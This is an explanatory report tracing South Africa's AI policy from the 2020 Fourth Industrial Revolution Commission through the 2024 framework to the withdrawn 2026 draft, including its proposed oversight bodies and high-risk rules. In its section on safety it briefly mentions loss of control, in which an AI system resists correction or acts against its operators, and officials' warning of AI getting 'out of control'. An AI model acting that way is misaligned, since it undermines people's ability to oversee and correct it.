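# South Africa's Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the national AI policy that followed

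## What was the Commission, and what did it recommend on AI?

South Africa has not adopted a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft on 26 April 2026 because its reference list contained fictitious sources, the government news agency SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A redraft is due before Cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

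That draft goes back to the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR, or the Commission), which President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed in 2019 and which reported in 2020. "Fourth Industrial Revolution", or 4IR, is a label for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, with AI at its centre. The Commission therefore covered much more than AI, including battery minerals, 3D printing, broadband and the school curriculum. Two later government documents, the National AI Policy Framework of August 2024 and the draft policy of April 2026, were devoted to AI.

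### Mandate, members and timetable

Ramaphosa first announced a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission" in his 2018 State of the Nation Address. The Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services, a forerunner of today's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT, or the department), called for members on 4 December 2018 in its *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). Although nominations closed six days later, about 700 applications came in. On 9 April 2019, the ministry published the members' names and the final terms of reference as *Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) in the Government Gazette, the official publication for laws, draft policies and notices.

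The Commission's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) reproduces its final terms of reference, which list nine tasks. The first was to develop an integrated national strategy and plan, with detailed measures to make agriculture, finance, mining, manufacturing and other key sectors globally competitive. The rest were to advise or make recommendations on research, skills and the future of work, infrastructure, a body to coordinate Fourth Industrial Revolution programmes, inclusion and the digital divide, small businesses, funding, and ways to measure results. None mentions ethics, safety or rights, though the task on inclusion comes closest. The 2018 version gave the Commission a duty to "mobilise resources", which the final version reduced to advising on strategies to mobilise them.

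President Ramaphosa chaired the Commission, and Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher and then vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, was his deputy, according to the Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*. But Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, then communications minister, wrote in the published report that Ramaphosa had delegated the chair to her office.

She counted 33 commissioners, while the executive summary gives 30. They included Thulani Dlamini, head of the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research; the astronomer Bernard Fanaroff; and the chief executives of the country's two largest mobile operators, Shameel Joosub of Vodacom and Rob Shuter of MTN. Vodacom, MTN and the universities of Johannesburg and Pretoria helped to resource the work, and the Commission thanked all four in its acknowledgements. The two operators stood to gain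 from the call for a "5G Express Policy" to speed up licensing.

The commissioners divided themselves into eight workstreams:

- infrastructure and resources
- science, technology and innovation
- economic and social impact
- human capital and the future world of work
- industrialisation and commercialisation
- policy and legal
- capital markets and financing
- integration, programme management and communications

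Ethics had no workstream of its own. It would have fit best in the policy and legal group, but that group's task was to recommend a coordinating mechanism and approaches to the digital divide.

At their first work session, on 8 June 2019, the commissioners promised a strategy by March 2020, according to the South African Government's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution meets to establish a roadmap* (2019). They gave Ramaphosa a draft diagnostic report on 7 November 2019, and the final version is dated March 2020. Ndabeni-Abrahams and Marwala handed the President the finished report on 6 August 2020, according to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). By then Covid-19 had damaged the economy, and Ramaphosa wanted 4IR to be "a pivot for economic recovery", according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa receives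 report on 4IR* (2020). Cabinet approved the report in September, and it appeared in the Gazette on 23 October 2020.

### From advice to policy to law

The Commission could only advise. The Presidency's *President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR* describes it as "tasked with advising the President and government as a whole". The President chose its members, could replace them and decided how long it would last. Gazetting the Commission's report did not change the report's standing. Sources differ on what Cabinet approved. According to SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020), Cabinet approved the report, while Mzekandaba (2020), in *It's time for a revolution*, writes that it approved the report's publication. Ndabeni-Abrahams's notice in the Gazette suggests that Cabinet approved only publication, since she published the text "for general information", wording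 that imposes no obligations.

To turn such advice into policy, a department has to write a policy document and take it to Cabinet. Officials also have to put the proposal through the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, a step the Commission called vital. The assessment is meant to anticipate unnecessary compliance costs, unintended consequences and implementation risks. Cabinet then releases a draft for public comment, the department revises it, and Cabinet adopts a final version. Cabinet approved the 2026 draft policy for comment on 25 March, and the Gazette of 10 April gave the public until 10 June to respond, but Malatsi withdrew the draft during the comment period. Cabinet also approved the withdrawal (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

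An adopted policy would guide government departments, but it would not by itself bind companies that build or sell AI. Binding rules need a bill that Parliament passes and the President signs, or regulations that a minister makes under an existing Act. The policy and binding rules can be developed separately. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members of Parliament's communications committee were considering a dedicated AI Act, while the officials redrafting the policy told the committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft.

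### The eight recommendations

The gazetted text consists of a summary report and a longer diagnostic report, which together contain three lists of recommendations that do not match. The summary report has eight recommendations. The diagnostic report has eight "major" ones in its executive summary and, going by the headings, seven key ones in its final chapter.

| Subject | Summary report | Executive summary of the diagnostic report | Headings of its final chapter |
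|---|---|---|---|
| AI | An AI institute for research and training | A National Institute for Artificial Intelligence | AI together with big data, blockchain and cybersecurity |
| Data | Secure public data, share anonymised data, explore a chief data officer | A National Data Centre; data policy as a theme for the National Research Foundation | State ownership of strategic data; secure citizens' data |
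| Cybersecurity | A stronger Comsec, the state's cybersecurity company | A National Cybersecurity Institute | Joined with AI |
| Legislation | Adapt regulation, train lawmakers | Review all legislation in line with 4IR | Update regulation |
| Skills | Redesign the skills system | Prepare for the future of work | Invest in human capacity |
| Infrastructure | Speed up the roll-out of 4IR infrastructure | Competitive connectivity | Build infrastructure and own some of it |
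| Industry | Subsidies and tax breaks | Incentives for using 4IR technologies | Incentives for future industries |
| Manufacturing | State-led research on advanced manufacturing and new materials | – | – |
| Coordination | A coordination council | – | – |
| Participation | – | – | Platforms for citizens |

The Commission's three lists of recommendations differ, so anyone crediting it with a later policy needs to specify which list they mean. AI, data and legislation appear in all three, but the coordination council appears only in the summary.

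The Commission called AI "a bedrock technology in the 4IR" and concluded that the state needed its own research and implementation capabilities. The institute it proposed would develop applications for health, agriculture, education, energy, manufacturing and tourism. It would also train people "across various sections of society" and ensure "positive social impact". That last phrase is the recommendation's only reference to ethics. The commissioners did not explain how the institute would judge social impact, or whether it would examine AI systems built by others.

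The commissioners wanted the state to use and share data while keeping its records safe, aims that are in tension. They called for accurate, standardised and integrated records on citizens to support electronic services in health, transport and justice, and for the release of anonymised datasets so that outsiders could help solve service delivery problems. To protect the records, they looked to Comsec and the possible appointment of a chief data officer. Elsewhere in the summary, they asked for an integrated data policy to align different departments' initiatives.

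The proposal on legislation is mostly about removing obstacles. The commissioners wanted regulation changed "to enable the desired progress", above all in intellectual property, and wanted legislators and members of the executive trained in 4IR and science. They also wanted a tax and regulatory regime for platform businesses that "fosters fair competition". They named five laws for possible amendment: the Space Affairs Act, the Disaster Management Act, and the Acts that govern the national space agency, the signal distributor Sentech and the weather service. The review was also to consider "co-ownership of closed data", so one aim seems to have been access to data held by state bodies. The list, which the commissioners said was incomplete, does not include the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law.

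The coordination council was meant to prevent duplication, working with the departments responsible for each programme and bringing in business, labour, universities and small firms. The commissioners had noticed that other countries put 4IR strategy under a high-level body that works across ministries. Alongside the council, they raised the possibility of merging teams and budgets within the state.

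The other recommendations concern industrial and educational policy. Their most distinctive idea is that the state, as the country's largest buyer, should use its purchasing to create a first market for new local industries. For schools, the commissioners saw more promise in teaching computational thinking than in handing out technology.

### Ethics, regulation and risk

The commissioners organised their work around two questions, "South Africa's economic competitiveness and the wellbeing of her people". By wellbeing they meant income, health, schooling and personal security, much of which they measured with the United Nations' Human Development Index, so the second question mostly did not lead them to discuss harm from AI. The danger they kept returning to was that the country would fall behind.

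The Commission raised ethics in its review of other countries' strategies. Because many governments had already published plans for AI, it chose to feature other subjects in its summary, such as manufacturing in Germany and Malaysia or digital government in Singapore. One of the eight lessons it drew was that a focus on regulation, ethics and the cultural aspects of the internet is needed to "ensure ethical and transparent use of these new technologies". In the diagnostic report, the commissioners illustrated this lesson with an example that wrongly credited Japan with the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and its draft *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

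The diagnostic report's country review mentions AI safety as a research goal only once, in the commissioners' summary of the United States government's 2016 research plan. One of the plan's aims is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. In the summary this became "the well-being and security of AI", and the plan's ethical, legal and societal implications became "moral, lawful, and cultural ramifications". Somebody seems to have reworded the source one synonym at a time, which makes the passage close to unreadable for anyone who does not already know the original.

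The commissioners were clearer about privacy. They wrote that "fundamental human rights are now intertwined with the protection of data", and warned of large privacy breaches by the state and others, and of the growing capacity of government and firms to watch people "in ever more areas of individuals' lives". But they also wanted the state to take a more central role in collecting and analysing data, and the safeguards in their data recommendation are cybersecurity and anonymisation. Cybersecurity keeps outsiders out of a database but offers little protection against misuse by the state agency that runs it, a risk the commissioners had themselves raised.

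The closest reference to bias is an entry in a short list of risks: inaccurate data used in decisions "could cause harm to various individuals or institutions". This concerns data quality, but a system trained on perfectly accurate records of past lending or hiring can still discriminate, because those records reflect past discrimination. That matters a good deal in a country the commissioners themselves called the world's most unequal. The summary's firm demand for "clear accountability" concerns who must carry out the recommendations and by when. None of the summary's eight recommendations would require anyone to test an AI system before use or give people a way to contest an automated decision.

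The commissioners were most concrete about jobs. They put real unemployment at nearly 39% and cited the World Economic Forum's forecast that 75 million jobs might be disrupted worldwide by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged. Despite the forecast net gain, they expected job losses to come first. They called urgently for reskilling and wanted social protection during the transition and new labour and tax law for the gig economy.

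The commissioners also noted that some people had cautioned against South Africa's ambitions because the country did not fully take part in the first three industrial revolutions. They answered that borders matter less now and change is faster, so latecomers can seize the opportunities more easily. Their own evidence makes this answer look optimistic. They reported that many sectors still operate at the level of the third revolution, that fixed broadband subscriptions are well below the world average, and that human development is the main constraint on growth. They also used the term 4IR inconsistently. In the summary they insisted that it differs from "Industry 4.0", the digitisation of manufacturing, but in the diagnostic report they treated the two as the same.

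### What came of the recommendations

The AI Institute of South Africa is the Commission's clearest concrete result. The department launched it on 30 November 2022 with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology, each of which hosts a hub, and presented it as the outcome of the Commission's recommendation. The University of Johannesburg is also a link to the Commission through Marwala, who led the university. It is much less certain whether the institute has become the research capability "embedded within the state" that the commissioners had in mind. The 2026 draft policy included a call to review the institute's mandate.

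The Commission's influence on the National Policy on Data and Cloud is harder to establish. The department published a draft in April 2021, six months after gazetting the Commission's report, and the final version in May 2024. The policy's subject and the timing of the draft are consistent with the Commission's influence. But the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services had already written of "an urgent need for development of a national data policy" in the concept document attached to the 2018 call for nominations, before the Commission existed. The Commission may well have strengthened the case for the policy, but it did not originate the idea, and a resemblance between its recommendations and the later policy cannot show how much it contributed.

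Doubts about delivery began before the commissioners had met. ITWeb, a technology news site, quoted a commentator who pointed out that the terms of reference called for only two meetings a year, which left the commission little scope. After publication, Ziyanda Ngcobo, a lawyer at the firm Webber Wentzel, argued that agile policy and regulation had to follow the report. The commissioners themselves had asked for deadlines that everyone in society could monitor, and the council was their main means of holding departments to those deadlines.

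In her remarks in the report, Ndabeni-Abrahams wrote that the department had begun work on a comprehensive implementation plan with milestones and timelines. She did not mention the council. The department released its first policy document on AI, the 2024 framework, almost four years after the report was gazetted.

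## What does the 2024 framework say about ethics, safety and governance?

The 2024 framework followed a discussion document on a national AI plan, which the department launched at a government summit on 5 April 2024. In the 53-page document, officials reviewed the state of AI in South Africa, called for state investment in locally developed AI and proposed developing a regulatory framework by 2027, according to the Mail & Guardian's *A strong South Africa AI plan could protect economy* (2024).

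The officials set out six ethical pillars: accountability, inclusivity, safety and reliability, fairness, transparency, and privacy and security. They also discussed severe risks in much more depth than the Commission had. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for Ethical Artificial Intelligence in South Africa* (Fokane, 2024) reproduces their list of possible future harms, which includes a few companies controlling the key AI models, dangerous decisions by autonomous machines, heavy job losses, crime, and "existential risks" should AI "get out of control" and pursue goals that harm humanity. The officials conceded that it was still unclear how best to regulate these harms.

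Reactions to the document were mixed. According to Mzekandaba (2024), in *South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*, the attorney Lucien Pierce found it full of jargon and errors, complained that it made nobody responsible for delivering anything, and wanted the department to rework it completely. Fin24's *It should be completely reworked* (2024) reported similar complaints from experts. But Johan Steyn, founder of the consultancy AIforBusiness.net, thought the document "quite comprehensive and well thought through", and the lawyers Bhagattjee and Stephens (2024), in *An initial step to establish an AI policy and regulatory framework*, considered it a positive start.

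Pierce and another lawyer, Nathan-Ross Adams of the firm Michalsons, objected that the officials had ignored the draft National Policy on Data and Cloud. None of the pillars in the 2024 framework refers to that policy, although AI systems depend on data and the same department finalised the policy only a month later.

### When the framework appeared

The department released the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) in August 2024. TechCentral's *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework* (2024) reported the release on 14 August, and Madondo's *The National AI Policy Framework* gives that day as the publication date. Other sources put publication in October. The law firm Michalsons gives the 16th, Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework that will shape South Africa's AI* gives the 25th, and the OECD's online *AI Policy Navigator*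 (2026) gives only the month.

The October dates seem to mark a formal call for comment on a text that had been public since August. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* dates the consultation from 25 October to 29 November. The department later used the August date in its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy* gives the framework an October date, citing the copy on the department's website.

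### The aim and the Futures Triangle

The 2024 framework aims to promote the use of AI to "drive economic growth, enhance societal well-being" and make South Africa a leader in AI innovation. Its "primary objective" is a strong AI ecosystem, built through research, skills and infrastructure. It calls ethical AI a cornerstone and says AI should support human decisions without replacing them.

To define the problem, they used the Futures Triangle, a planning method associated with the futurist Sohail Inayatullah. It sets three forces against one another, and the drafters listed four factors under each:

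- **Push of the present:** rapid technical progress, economic need, demand for better services, and pressure to match international rules on AI.
- **Pull of the future:** economic transformation, social equity, sustainable development, and leadership in Africa and beyond.
- **Weight of the past:** the digital divide, historical inequities, resistance to change within institutions, and outdated regulation.

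The twelve factors explain why South Africa should adopt AI and what might slow adoption, but none of them is a harm that AI might cause. The framework lists existing law among the obstacles, much as the Commission did. The drafters recognised that rushing to adopt AI could clash with the digital divide and economic inequality, and they wanted investment in basic digital infrastructure to reduce that conflict. They also named job displacement, privacy concerns and "ethical dilemmas" as risks, but in the rationale for having a policy, not in the triangle. Their method of analysis therefore gave them little to say about which AI systems are dangerous, or to whom.

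### The twelve pillars

The framework's text has twelve pillars, but its contents page lists only nine, omitting human control, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. This may be why Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) counted nine in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*.

Four pillars have mainly economic or capacity goals:

- **Talent:** AI in the curriculum from basic to tertiary education, specialised training, and partnerships between universities and industry.
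- **Digital infrastructure:** supercomputers, 4G and 5G networks, and high-capacity fibre.
- **Research, development and innovation:** research centres, public-private partnerships, and funding for AI research and start-ups.
- **Public sector implementation:** AI to make the state more efficient, with guidelines for its ethical use in government.

The other eight pillars deal mainly with ethics, safety or governance. By number of pillars, the framework heavily emphasises ethics, whereas none of the Commission's eight summary recommendations was mainly about ethics. But most of these pillars consist of two or three bullet points, and few identify anyone who would have to act.

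| Pillar | What the drafters wanted | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | Guidelines in line with human rights; compliance with relevant laws | Not stated |
| Privacy and data protection | Standard data practices, stronger data protection law, openness about how AI uses and stores data | Public and private sectors, for data practices only |
| Safety and security | Cybersecurity for AI systems; frameworks to identify and reduce risks | Not stated |
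| Transparency and explainability | Understandable outputs, openness about data and decision criteria, public awareness campaigns | Developers and organisations, mentioned in passing |
| Fairness | Methods to find and reduce bias; training data that represent all demographics | Not stated |
| Human control | Human oversight of critical decisions; decision-making frameworks that put human judgment first | Not stated |
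| Professional responsibility | A code of conduct and ethics training | AI professionals, though not who writes the code |
| Cultural and human values | AI that promotes wellbeing, equality and sustainability; diverse stakeholders in policymaking | Not stated |

No one is assigned to enforce the pillars in this group, and none of them has a deadline or a budget. The closest they come to imposing a duty is calling for compliance with relevant laws, which is already required. The only pillar that offers funding is the one on research and innovation, and it gives no amount.

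Human control could have the most practical effect of the eight. The framework calls for a person to be involved in "critical AI decisions", especially where generative AI is in use. If this covers loans, welfare payments or medical triage, it could change how banks, government departments and hospitals work. But the framework does not define "critical" or say whether the person must be able to overrule the system or need only sign off on its output. A bank could argue that it met the standard by having an employee approve hundreds of automated refusals an hour.

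Transparency is the longest pillar. The drafters gave four reasons for wanting AI systems that people can understand: trust, accountability, the detection of bias, and better models. Their references include a well-known paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose title urges people to stop explaining "black box" models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. The drafters did not choose between these approaches, although the choice matters in practice because an explanation produced after the fact may not reflect how a model reached its decision. They also did not say whether a person turned down by an AI system would be entitled to an explanation or could appeal.

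The framework clearly improves on the Commission's treatment of fairness. It recognises that skewed training data can lead AI systems to amplify bias, and it proposes using more representative data. This would help where a system works badly for groups missing from its data, but it would do less about records that cover everyone and reflect past discrimination. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, an AI ethics researcher, described that danger to the Mail & Guardian in May, saying that an AI system will "simply latch onto a pattern", which in South Africa could shut some social groups out of education or mortgages. The framework also proposes methods to identify and reduce bias, which could cover this problem, but it does not specify the methods or who would have to use them.

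Privacy is the one area where South Africa already had both a law, POPIA, and a body to enforce it, the Information Regulator. Fokane reported that the regulator had begun researching AI's effects on privacy and had set up an AI reference group. The framework's privacy pillar mentions a need to strengthen "existing data protection regulations" but doesn't name POPIA or the regulator.

### What "safety" means in the framework

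The safety and security pillar is meant "to protect citizens and infrastructure". The first of its two parts is cybersecurity, which is intended to "safeguard AI systems" against attack. This protects people indirectly by keeping criminals from tampering with systems that people rely on, but a secure system can still give dangerous advice or help a user plan a crime.

The second part is a single line on developing frameworks to identify and mitigate AI risks. It is broad enough to include almost anything, but it does not specify which risks matter most, how officials would measure them, or what level of risk would be unacceptable. The framework does not call for testing before release, reports of serious incidents, or a power to take a dangerous system off the market.

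None of the pillars mentions severe misuse, such as using AI to build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which an AI system resists correction or acts against its operators' wishes. The pillar called "human control of technology" is instead about people reviewing individual decisions. The framework singles out generative AI for human oversight but sets no requirements for the companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

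In April, four months before the framework, the department's officials listed crime and AI getting "out of control" among possible harms. Their list was short and speculative, and they offered no remedy, so there was little to carry over. Even so, the framework is weaker on severe risks than the April document.

### How it compares with the Commission's report

The framework lists the Commission's diagnostic report among its twelve references, but its body text does not mention the Commission and has no citations to show what the drafters took from any of the twelve. Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* treats the Commission as the start of the policy process and credits it with setting the tone, which seems about right. The report and the framework overlap most on skills and infrastructure, but almost any national technology plan would include these, so the overlap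 is weak evidence of direct influence.

| Commission's subject | Nearest match in the 2024 framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI institute | Dedicated AI research centres | Changed |
| Data | Standard data practices and stronger data protection | Changed; anonymised data sharing and a chief data officer dropped |
| Cybersecurity | Protection for AI systems | Changed; no role for Comsec |
| Legislation | AI regulations and possibly an AI Act | Carried over and made specific to AI; training for lawmakers dropped |
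| Skills | AI education and continuous training | Carried over |
| Infrastructure | Faster networks and supercomputers | Carried over; state ownership dropped |
| Industry | Support for AI research and start-ups | Narrowed |
| Advanced manufacturing | None | Dropped |
| Coordination council | None among the pillars | Dropped |
| Platforms for citizens | Stakeholder engagement and awareness campaigns | Changed |
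| None | Ethical guidelines, explainability, bias, human oversight and professional conduct | New |

Some of these changes reflect the narrower subject, since a framework on AI has little need for a programme on new materials. It is harder to explain why the research pillar calls for dedicated AI research centres without mentioning the AI Institute of South Africa, which already existed.

Dropping the coordination council was probably the more damaging change, because the framework depends on several departments. For example, the education departments are largely responsible for skills, and each department for the AI it uses.

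The 2024 framework goes further than the Commission on regulation. Like the Commission, it supports updating laws that hinder new technology, but it also describes the future policy as the "foundational basis" for AI regulations and potentially an AI Act, which would "protect citizens from potential harms".

### The consultation

The department received 32 submissions on the framework, according to the explanatory note to its 2026 draft policy. The note does not identify the senders or show how many were from companies, regulators, universities or civil society. Thirty-two is a small number for a policy that would affect every sector, and the way the department ran the consultation may be part of the reason. In late August, lawyers at Bowmans wrote in TechCentral's *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (2024) that it was not yet clear how or when the consultation would run,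 although the department had said it wanted to finish by the end of September.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a summary of its submission. Mozilla welcomed the framework's focus on human-centred AI, fairness and privacy but complained that the department had not made the document easy for the public to access. It wanted clear ways to enforce the ethical guidelines, a firm commitment to open-source AI, and links between AI governance and existing data policies. It also asked for more on local AI infrastructure, competition, environmental effects and the treatment of workers. Pierce and Adams had raised the same objection about data policies in April.

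At a conference in February 2025, the department gave its own account of the public's input (Tredger, 2025, *#ITWebAI2025*). It said contributors had stressed a risk-based approach to privacy and wanted links to existing laws such as the Cybercrimes Act and the Consumer Protection Act. The department also described some pillars in more detail than the framework does. Human control now included "specific thresholds for human intervention" and the option of dealing with a real person. Dumisani Sondlo, an official in the department, named three regulators whose work the government wanted to align: the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission and ICASA, the communications regulator.

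The department also mentioned foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which many applications are built, in its account. It placed them under research and innovation, alongside exports of intellectual property. It seems to have seen them as something for South Africa to develop, and only secondarily, if at all, as a source of risk.

### Criticism and the department's defence

Legal commentators were fairly positive about the framework. The law firm ITLawCo's *SA National AI Policy Framework* calls it "a robust starting point" that the department could still improve. The most detailed criticism came from Timcke and colleagues at Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank. They praised the emphasis on evidence in policymaking, but found that the department had not assigned specific responsibilities, that funding for new structures was unclear, and that a proposed multi-stakeholder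 platform to guide implementation lacked details about who would sit on it and how it would make decisions.

They also thought the framework was poorly connected to other policies, including the National Development Plan, the African Union's AI strategy and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The criticism about the National Development Plan is a little harsh, since the framework does mention the plan as part of the "pull of the future", though only in one sentence. The weak connection to African policy is more surprising. The International Science Council (2025) notes that South Africa played a key role in developing an AI blueprint for Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The framework does not include that blueprint in its references.

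Several of their other points concern economic power. They wanted more on workers' bargaining power, the loss of skilled people to other countries, dependence on hardware controlled by firms in the United States, Europe and China, and the cost of internet access, which they regard as one of the main barriers to using AI. These are governance questions as much as economic ones. For example, a government that relies on foreign companies for its models and chips may find it hard to impose conditions on them.

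The researchers also pointed out that AI includes different models that may need different rules. Apart from its brief reference to generative AI, the framework does not distinguish between them, so its pillars apply equally to a spam filter and to a system that decides who receives a welfare grant.

The department answered that the framework was only a "first step" towards a policy. This is a reasonable defence of some of the omissions, because the drafters assigned funding, responsibilities and timelines to a later phase. They divided policymaking into formulation, adoption, implementation, and monitoring and evaluation. The framework belongs to the first phase, and those details belong to the third. Sondlo made a related argument in February 2025, saying that the department had brought its questions to stakeholders and would "rather have people contest ideas" than take potshots at government.

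The defence is less convincing for the content of the pillars. The drafters describe the formulation phase as the time to identify problems and analyse their causes, so it was the right time to say which AI systems could do serious harm and which decisions need human involvement. Timcke and colleagues also argued that it was "not too early" to discuss institutional arrangements. The department could also have used feedback from critics of the April document, who had already complained that nobody was responsible for its goals.

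Sondlo expected the framework to go for official evaluation in April 2025 as part of a gazetted process. The department published its next text, the draft policy, in the Gazette a year later.

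## What did the 2026 draft policy add?

The 2026 draft policy went further than the 2024 framework mainly by proposing bodies to oversee AI and duties for the organisations that build or use it. The 86-page draft was the department's first attempt to set out who would supervise AI, which systems would face stricter rules, and what people could do if an AI system harmed them. *South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy published for public comment* (Coelho, Ramages and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the draft was not binding law. Malatsi later withdrew the draft.

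### Origins, vision and pillars

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies based the draft on the 2024 framework, submissions on it, and consultations within government. The reference list names 28 contributors, including Microsoft, Huawei, the Banking Association of South Africa, the state electricity company Eskom, the Information Regulator and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law. Companies and industry associations outnumber civil society groups on the list.

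The 2026 draft policy mentions the Commission's report three times. Section 1.3 lists it among the national initiatives that the policy would help to realise, section 1.4 says the policy integrates "insights" from it, and the references include the Commission's diagnostic report. The draft does not identify any insight or recommendation taken from the report. It does revive the Commission's idea of a central coordinating body, without crediting the Commission.

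The draft's vision statement was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". Only the word "inclusive" touched on rights, and nothing addressed safety. The six pillars, which the drafters divided into 14 "building blocks", were more balanced.

| Pillar | Building blocks |
|---|---|
| Capacity and talent development | Education, training and industry collaboration; digital infrastructure |
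| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Research, development and innovation; start-ups and small firms |
| Responsible governance | Safety and security; privacy and data protection; professional responsibility |
| Ethical and inclusive AI | Ethical guidelines; fairness and bias |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | Cultural and human values; global collaboration and competitiveness |
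| Human-centred deployment | Human control of technology; transparency and explainability; public sector implementation |

The 2026 draft turned all twelve pillars of the 2024 framework into building blocks and added two mainly economic ones, on start-ups and on global competitiveness. Ethics, safety and governance therefore had a slightly smaller share of the headings, but the draft was much more specific about them.

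### Seven new bodies

The drafters proposed to establish:

- **A National AI Commission, or National AI Office,** to coordinate policy and its implementation, bring together government, industry and civil society, and monitor progress. It could have housed some of the other bodies.
- **An AI Ethics Board** to enforce ethical standards on bias, privacy and fairness.
- **An AI Regulatory Authority** to monitor compliance, audit systems, issue certificates, and assess effects on gender and human rights.
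- **An AI Ombudsperson** to let people challenge decisions made with AI and obtain redress.
- **An AI Insurance Superfund** to compensate people or organisations harmed by AI where it is hard to determine who is liable.
- **A National AI Safety Institute** to advance the science of AI safety with similar institutes abroad, and to write guidelines.
- **An Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre** to make services more efficient "in each sector of government and society".

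The monitoring centre would have used AI to run services, while the other six bodies would have overseen AI, studied it or dealt with its harms. The draft also proposed combining data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". Together, these plans could have given the state considerable power to watch people, and the draft set no specific limits on either.

The Ombudsperson would have filled a gap in both earlier documents, but the draft policy did not specify whether the office could overturn a decision or only recommend a remedy.

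The drafters modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund, the state body that compensates people injured on South Africa's roads, but did not specify who would pay for it. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) presumed that taxpayers would. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology developers, assumed a levy on companies and urged the department to drop the idea. It argued that pooling the cost of harm weakens the incentive to prevent it, and that the Road Accident Fund has struggled to stay solvent even though it covers only a narrow, well-understood kind of injury. The incentive argument is weaker here than it would be for a fund that covers every harm, because the Superfund was for cases where nobody could establish who was liable, and victims in those cases may otherwise get nothing.

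Existing regulators would have kept their roles. A National AI Regulatory Forum, run by the department, would have brought together ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, and the trade and industry department. The draft did not list the new AI Regulatory Authority as a member, although it would have needed to coordinate with all of them. ICASA would also have required impact assessments for high-risk systems used by the telecoms companies and broadcasters it licenses.

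The proposed bodies' duties overlapped most clearly on bias. The Ethics Board would have enforced rules on it, the Regulatory Authority would have audited for it, and the South African Human Rights Commission would have addressed it. The drafters also wanted an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes systems, but didn't explain whether this was the Regulatory Authority, which would also have issued certificates. In one place they called that authority a "Regulatory Council". In *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a lawyer at Werksmans, warned of turf disputes, diluted accountability, and institutions without the money, staff or political independence to do their jobs. ACT wanted a single coordinating function instead.

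### Rules for high-risk systems

The drafters proposed to sort AI systems by the harm they could cause and to regulate the most dangerous ones strictly, an approach they took partly from the European Union's AI Act. They did not define a high-risk system but gave examples, including systems that control water, energy or emergency services, and those used in credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare. The main duties were:

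- **Impact assessments** of a system's effects on human rights, gender equality and society.
- **Testing and audits** for bias, with public access to the audits.
- **Certification** of high-stakes systems by an independent body, repeated periodically.
- **Explanation** of how a system reaches its decisions, to a standard of "sufficient explainability".
- **Notice** in plain language to people affected by an automated decision, with a way to challenge it.
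- **Accountability** that leads to a named official or organisation.
- **Human oversight**, with set points at which a person must step in.

Each of these went further than the broad aspirations of the 2024 framework, but the draft was inconsistent about how widely they applied. One passage required gender and human rights assessments for "all AI systems", which conflicted with the draft's commitment not to burden low-risk uses.

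The drafters used "sufficient" to keep the demands proportionate, because they did not want to reject every opaque system and wanted to spare less risky applications. But they gave no test of what would suffice. Burger-Smidt thought the word could entrench a lower standard than many multinationals already meet under British or European law.

The draft policy says that critical systems "should include built-in safety brakes and remain under human control always". It does not describe a safety brake, though the phrase suggests a way for a person to halt a system or limit what it does. The draft also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of oversight. In this training method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This can improve a model's general behaviour, but it does not let anyone stop a particular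 decision.

### Two examples: a credit score and a foreign model

The duties would have fallen unevenly, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a South African bank uses its own model to decide who gets a loan. In the second, a foreign company sells South African businesses access to a powerful general-purpose model.

| | Bank's credit-scoring model | General-purpose model from abroad |
|---|---|---|
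| High-risk? | Yes, going by the drafters' examples | Depends on how customers use it |
| Testing | Bias tests, audits and certification | No specific tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Explanation | Reasons that an applicant can understand | A general duty on developers, with no standard for a model with many uses |
| Notice and challenge | For every applicant affected | Where an organisation uses the model to make decisions about people |
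| Accountability | A named person or entity | "Local accountability standards", not defined |
| Main supervisors | AI Regulatory Authority, Information Regulator and financial regulators | Not specified for the model itself |

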